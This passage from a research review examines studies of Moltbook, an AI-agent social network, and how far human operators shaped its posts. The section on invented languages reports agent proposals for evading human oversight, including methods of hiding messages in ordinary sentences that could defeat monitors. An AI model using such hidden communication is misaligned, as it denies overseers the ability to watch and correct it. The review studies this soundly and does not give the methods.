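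If people wrote some of the posts, Moltbook's resemblance to human communities is weaker evidence about agents, because people would have helped produce it. The difference in upvotes is harder to explain by human posters, because Reddit's users don't show the same pattern. The team tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, contentious content or a ceiling on upvotes could explain the difference. None did, and the exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873.

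But none of those tests dealt with scripts. A program that comments on every post and never votes would also make comments grow faster than upvotes. If it left one freshly worded comment on each post, it would pass the team's spam filter, which looks only for duplicates and for floods from a few accounts. The data therefore don't support calling the pattern a "stable signature of AI agents," though it is one of the best-established facts about Moltbook. It lasted for eight months, while some of the regularities from the launch disappeared, so every study of the first week, including Holtz's, calls for caution.

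Feng and colleagues tested whether agents write about the interests they declare. They scored how close each post was in meaning to the agent's public description, then repeated this with randomly assigned descriptions. They counted a post as matching if it scored higher than 95% of the random pairs. Only 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments matched. Since 5% of random pairs would match by definition, posts matched the descriptions hardly better than chance.

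Feng and colleagues found that an account's public description predicts very little of what it posts. They couldn't see the agents' real personas, which are in SOUL.md, so the finding doesn't show that agents ignore their personas. Any token claims left in the calculation would also have lowered the result, because they wouldn't match any account's declared interests.

Human influence could more easily explain Feng and colleagues' conclusion that agents respond to social rewards. Agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially agents with high karma. But an operator who sees a post succeed may ask for more like it, and at least one operator Lai and colleagues interviewed cared mainly about karma. Karma also accumulates, so accounts that keep posting would end up with more of it even if upvotes had no effect on them. Feng and colleagues also found 305 posts complaining about the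 flood of token claims, which they read as agents enforcing norms. With so few posts, annoyed operators could have prompted all of them.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, were the most careful about authorship. They studied posts from 15 days in April and May that spoke for AI agents as a group. A post counted as a "strong identity claim" if it identified with AI agents and did at least two of three other things: claimed that agents share the same circumstances, contrasted them with outsiders such as AI companies, or said what agents are owed or what threatens them. A language model classified the posts, but a second model that checked 50 of the strong claims classified only 19 the same way.

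Cha and Kim found strong claims in 11.9% of posts about legal events, compared with 3.0% of posts that weren't about news. But two accounts wrote 44% of all the strong claims, and a single account wrote 46% of those about legal events. Once Cha and Kim allowed for who was posting, the evidence that agents in general were reacting to legal events was no longer statistically reliable.

Cha and Kim state that they couldn't verify that every account was non-human, so their claims about "agents" concern only the text. Most of their conclusions therefore hold regardless of who wrote the posts. They also point out that one system may run several personas, in which case a single operator could have produced nearly half of what looked like a collective identity.

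They regard the lack of a human comparison as their most important gap. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, 2026) includes such a comparison. Training a language model further on Moltbook posts lowered its truthfulness score from 0.366 to 0.187, but training on the same amount of Reddit text produced a similar fall, so the effect does not seem specific to agents' writing.

### Whether behaviour can reveal an operator's orders

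These studies leave open whether better analysis of the posts could tell which ones humans ordered. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that it can't. Some of them had also worked on the study of Moltbook's archived instruction files.

Their argument starts with any post that an agent made without an order, such as TidepoolClerk's post about the laptop. An observer can record its text, time, submolt, votes and replies. But if an operator had privately told the agent to write on that subject, in that style, at about that time, the public record would be identical, so it can't establish whether the agent was following an order. The researchers present this as a conjecture and support it with this construction instead of a formal proof.

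The argument applies to people as well as AI agents. If an employee praises their company online, a reader can't tell from the comment whether a manager asked for it, but an investigator could read the emails or question the manager. The limit applies to someone who sees only public behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' prompts.

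The argument also shows only that an order is possible, not that it is as likely as the alternative. A post can still be evidence, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

$$\frac{P(\text{ordered}\mid \text{post})}{P(\text{not ordered}\mid \text{post})} = \frac{P(\text{ordered})}{P(\text{not ordered})} \times \frac{P(\text{post}\mid \text{ordered})}{P(\text{post}\mid \text{not ordered})}$$

As an invented example, suppose operators order one post in five, and ordered posts are ten times as likely as others to advertise the operator's product. An advertisement would then have a 71% chance of being an ordered post, compared with 20% for a post picked at random.

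Estimating the "ten times" requires a set of posts whose origin is known, and Moltbook doesn't provide one. The pessimism of *Behind the Prompt* is therefore justified for the existing data. But I disagree with its claim that this is "not a detection problem awaiting better tools", because labelled examples would allow useful estimates even though they couldn't settle every case.

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception for speed. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, a person probably did not give it an order about that event. Such speed rules out live dictation, but the 24-second comments that Holtz measured could still follow a standing order, because an operator can tell an agent in advance to comment on every new post. A slow response is not evidence either way.

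Researchers also compared groups of agents, hoping that the differences would be informative where single posts are not. They divided agents by karma, verified email, links to an owner and similar signals. In the low-scoring group, 52% of agents counted as "one-shot", compared with 18% in the high-scoring group. The comparison separates established accounts from marginal ones quite well, but it doesn't measure how many agents were following human orders.

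Moltbook itself could learn more about its visitors than an outside observer could. *Whose Agent Are You?* recorded how each visitor's software set up its connection and formatted its requests, and how the mouse moved. In the experiment, these records were enough to tell six web agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers apart without error. Moltbook would have less data, since posts arrive through the API without mouse movements, and a person can paste the same command that an agent would run. Every agent tested was also following the researchers' instructions, and the method identifies only the software that visited a site, so it could not show whether a person came up with the idea for a post.

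### Languages that agents may have invented

Who wrote a post matters most when researchers draw conclusions about safety from it. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) searched the Moltbook Files for posts proposing new languages. Simple rules found about 6,000 candidates, and a language model narrowed these to 518. Of those, 166 proposed ways to use fewer tokens, 106 proposed new natural languages, and 59 proposed languages for avoiding human oversight.

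The 59 worrying posts make up about one in 4,000 of the roughly 232,000 posts in the dataset, so a tiny amount of human writing could account for all of them. They also come from the site's first twelve days, when proposals for private communication were attracting attention on X and some of the accounts making these proposals had messaging apps to promote.

*Autoreflection* describes a post called "Moltspeak v0.1" that shows how hard it can be to tell who was behind a post. An account named void_watcher published it on 31 January, and version 0.2 never appeared. The account presented it as the work of six agents who had argued about whether the language should exist. In another post, void_watcher described creating three agents to debate what to do about humans. It might likewise have created the six agents for a debate, and its operator might have asked it to.

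Beltoft and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate how well the posts aligned with human interests, and it rated posts about avoiding oversight lower than the others. The ratings describe only the text, so a sinister proposal that a person wrote as a joke would also get a low rating. *When Agents Talk* points out that harmful activity on Moltbook needn't reflect the agent's own intent, because an operator can write harmful aims into the agent's files.

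Two of their other findings don't depend on who wrote the posts. Language models could learn all the proposed languages from the descriptions alone, and some of the proposals were surprisingly sophisticated methods for hiding messages inside ordinary sentences. A method that a person invented and gave to agents could defeat a monitor just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure how autonomously the agents devised the languages, but argue that watching surface behaviour may soon not be enough to control groups of agents. The evidence supports that warning about capability, but not a claim that agents on Moltbook wanted to escape oversight.

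### Agents with known instructions

The most direct remedy is for researchers to run the agents themselves. The Columbia team did this for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. Its thirteen agents were a control, four with different personas, four that differed from the control only in their language model, and four that differed only in their working rules.

The persona had the largest effect on how much agents wrote, but the model also changed where they posted. The agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 took part only in the "general" submolt, while the control, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, took part in eight submolts.

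Of the four agents with different working rules, two could act freely and two had to check each action for accuracy and safety first. In each pair, one agent kept its memory between sessions and the other lost it. The table shows how many submolts each agent took part in.

| Rule about acting | Kept its memory | Lost its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 8 | 5 |
| Checked each action first | 4 | 11 |

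The researchers suggest that an agent without memory explores more widely because it can't form habits. That fits the second row, but in the first row the agent without memory explored less. With only one agent per combination, chance could easily explain both results.

Even so, this design can support conclusions that a crawl can't. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they know that Contrarian argued a lot because they gave it an argumentative persona. They can't say what an agent would do without instructions, because there is no such agent. Even the control had a default persona and a routine of commenting on three posts at every visit.

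The design takes a lot of resources. The thirteen agents ran roughly 5,200 sessions in a week, and the team sometimes had to restart sessions by hand. It is also unknown who controls the other accounts on Moltbook, so a person may have written the posts the agents replied to. The experiment itself adds to this uncertainty, since anyone else crawling the site that week would have recorded the thirteen as ordinary agents.

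A larger version, like the controlled experiments Li recommends, could provide the labelled examples that Moltbook lacks. Researchers could run 100 agents, secretly order posts from half of them, and ask others to identify that half. This would measure a method's overall error rate to within about ten percentage points. At Columbia's pace, the experiment would take about 40,000 sessions a week.

### Logs and ownership records

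Researchers could ask operators for the records of existing agents instead of running new ones. With a complete log, they could often determine who had the idea for a post, which they can't do reliably from interviews.

The main problem with asking operators to share their agents' logs is privacy. An agent that reads its operator's email will have private messages in its logs, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. Volunteers would also be a biased sample, because someone who dictated a viral hoax has little reason to hand over the proof. Operators could also edit the logs before sharing them. If they deposited a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a third party, researchers could detect later changes, but not orders that the operator had kept out of the log from the start.

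Grouping accounts by owner needs much less cooperation. It doesn't reveal who wrote a post, but it stops one person's agents from counting as independent witnesses. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with this formula:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of posts, *m* is the number per owner, and *ρ* measures how alike one owner's posts are, from 0 (no more alike than posts by different owners) to 1 (identical). If 50 owners each have 20 posts and *ρ* is 0.5, their 1,000 posts carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

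Records of who owns each agent are poor. Feng and colleagues had an owner's X account for only 35.3% of agents, and the thousands of agents listed under Matt Schlicht's handle in *MoltGraph* suggest that some records are wrong. Matching agents to real people more thoroughly would help, but it would expose owners to scrutiny that many of them probably didn't expect.

### Closed replicas without people

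Researchers can remove most of the uncertainty by building their own closed forum or town. Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, runs simulated towns where agents hold roles, earn a currency and vote. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, the agents began warning each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would consult the record of what they did. They used the phrase more than 5,000 times, although nobody running the experiment had written or asked for it.

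On Moltbook, nobody could have ruled out that a person planted the phrase. The closed town makes the claim about wording believable, but its designers still influenced the theme by building a world with lasting memory and money, where a saying about records makes sense. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform other researchers built to study how communication evolves in populations of agents. In such a setting, researchers can repeat a run and change one condition at a time.

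A closed, simulated town is less realistic than Moltbook. It has no strangers promoting crypto coins and no audience on X, and its results may depend on rules that the designers chose. Garcia's team value Moltbook because many different people set up its agents for their own purposes, but neither kind of study can replace the other.

A closed replica of Moltbook's launch week would be especially useful. Researchers could give several thousand agents the default persona, the archived instructions and the models available in January 2026, then count how often they proposed secret languages or wrote about consciousness. If these themes appeared about as often as they did on Moltbook, human authorship would not be needed to explain them. If they were much rarer, human steering would become a more likely explanation. The experiment would be expensive, and it will get harder to run as AI companies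 retire the models.
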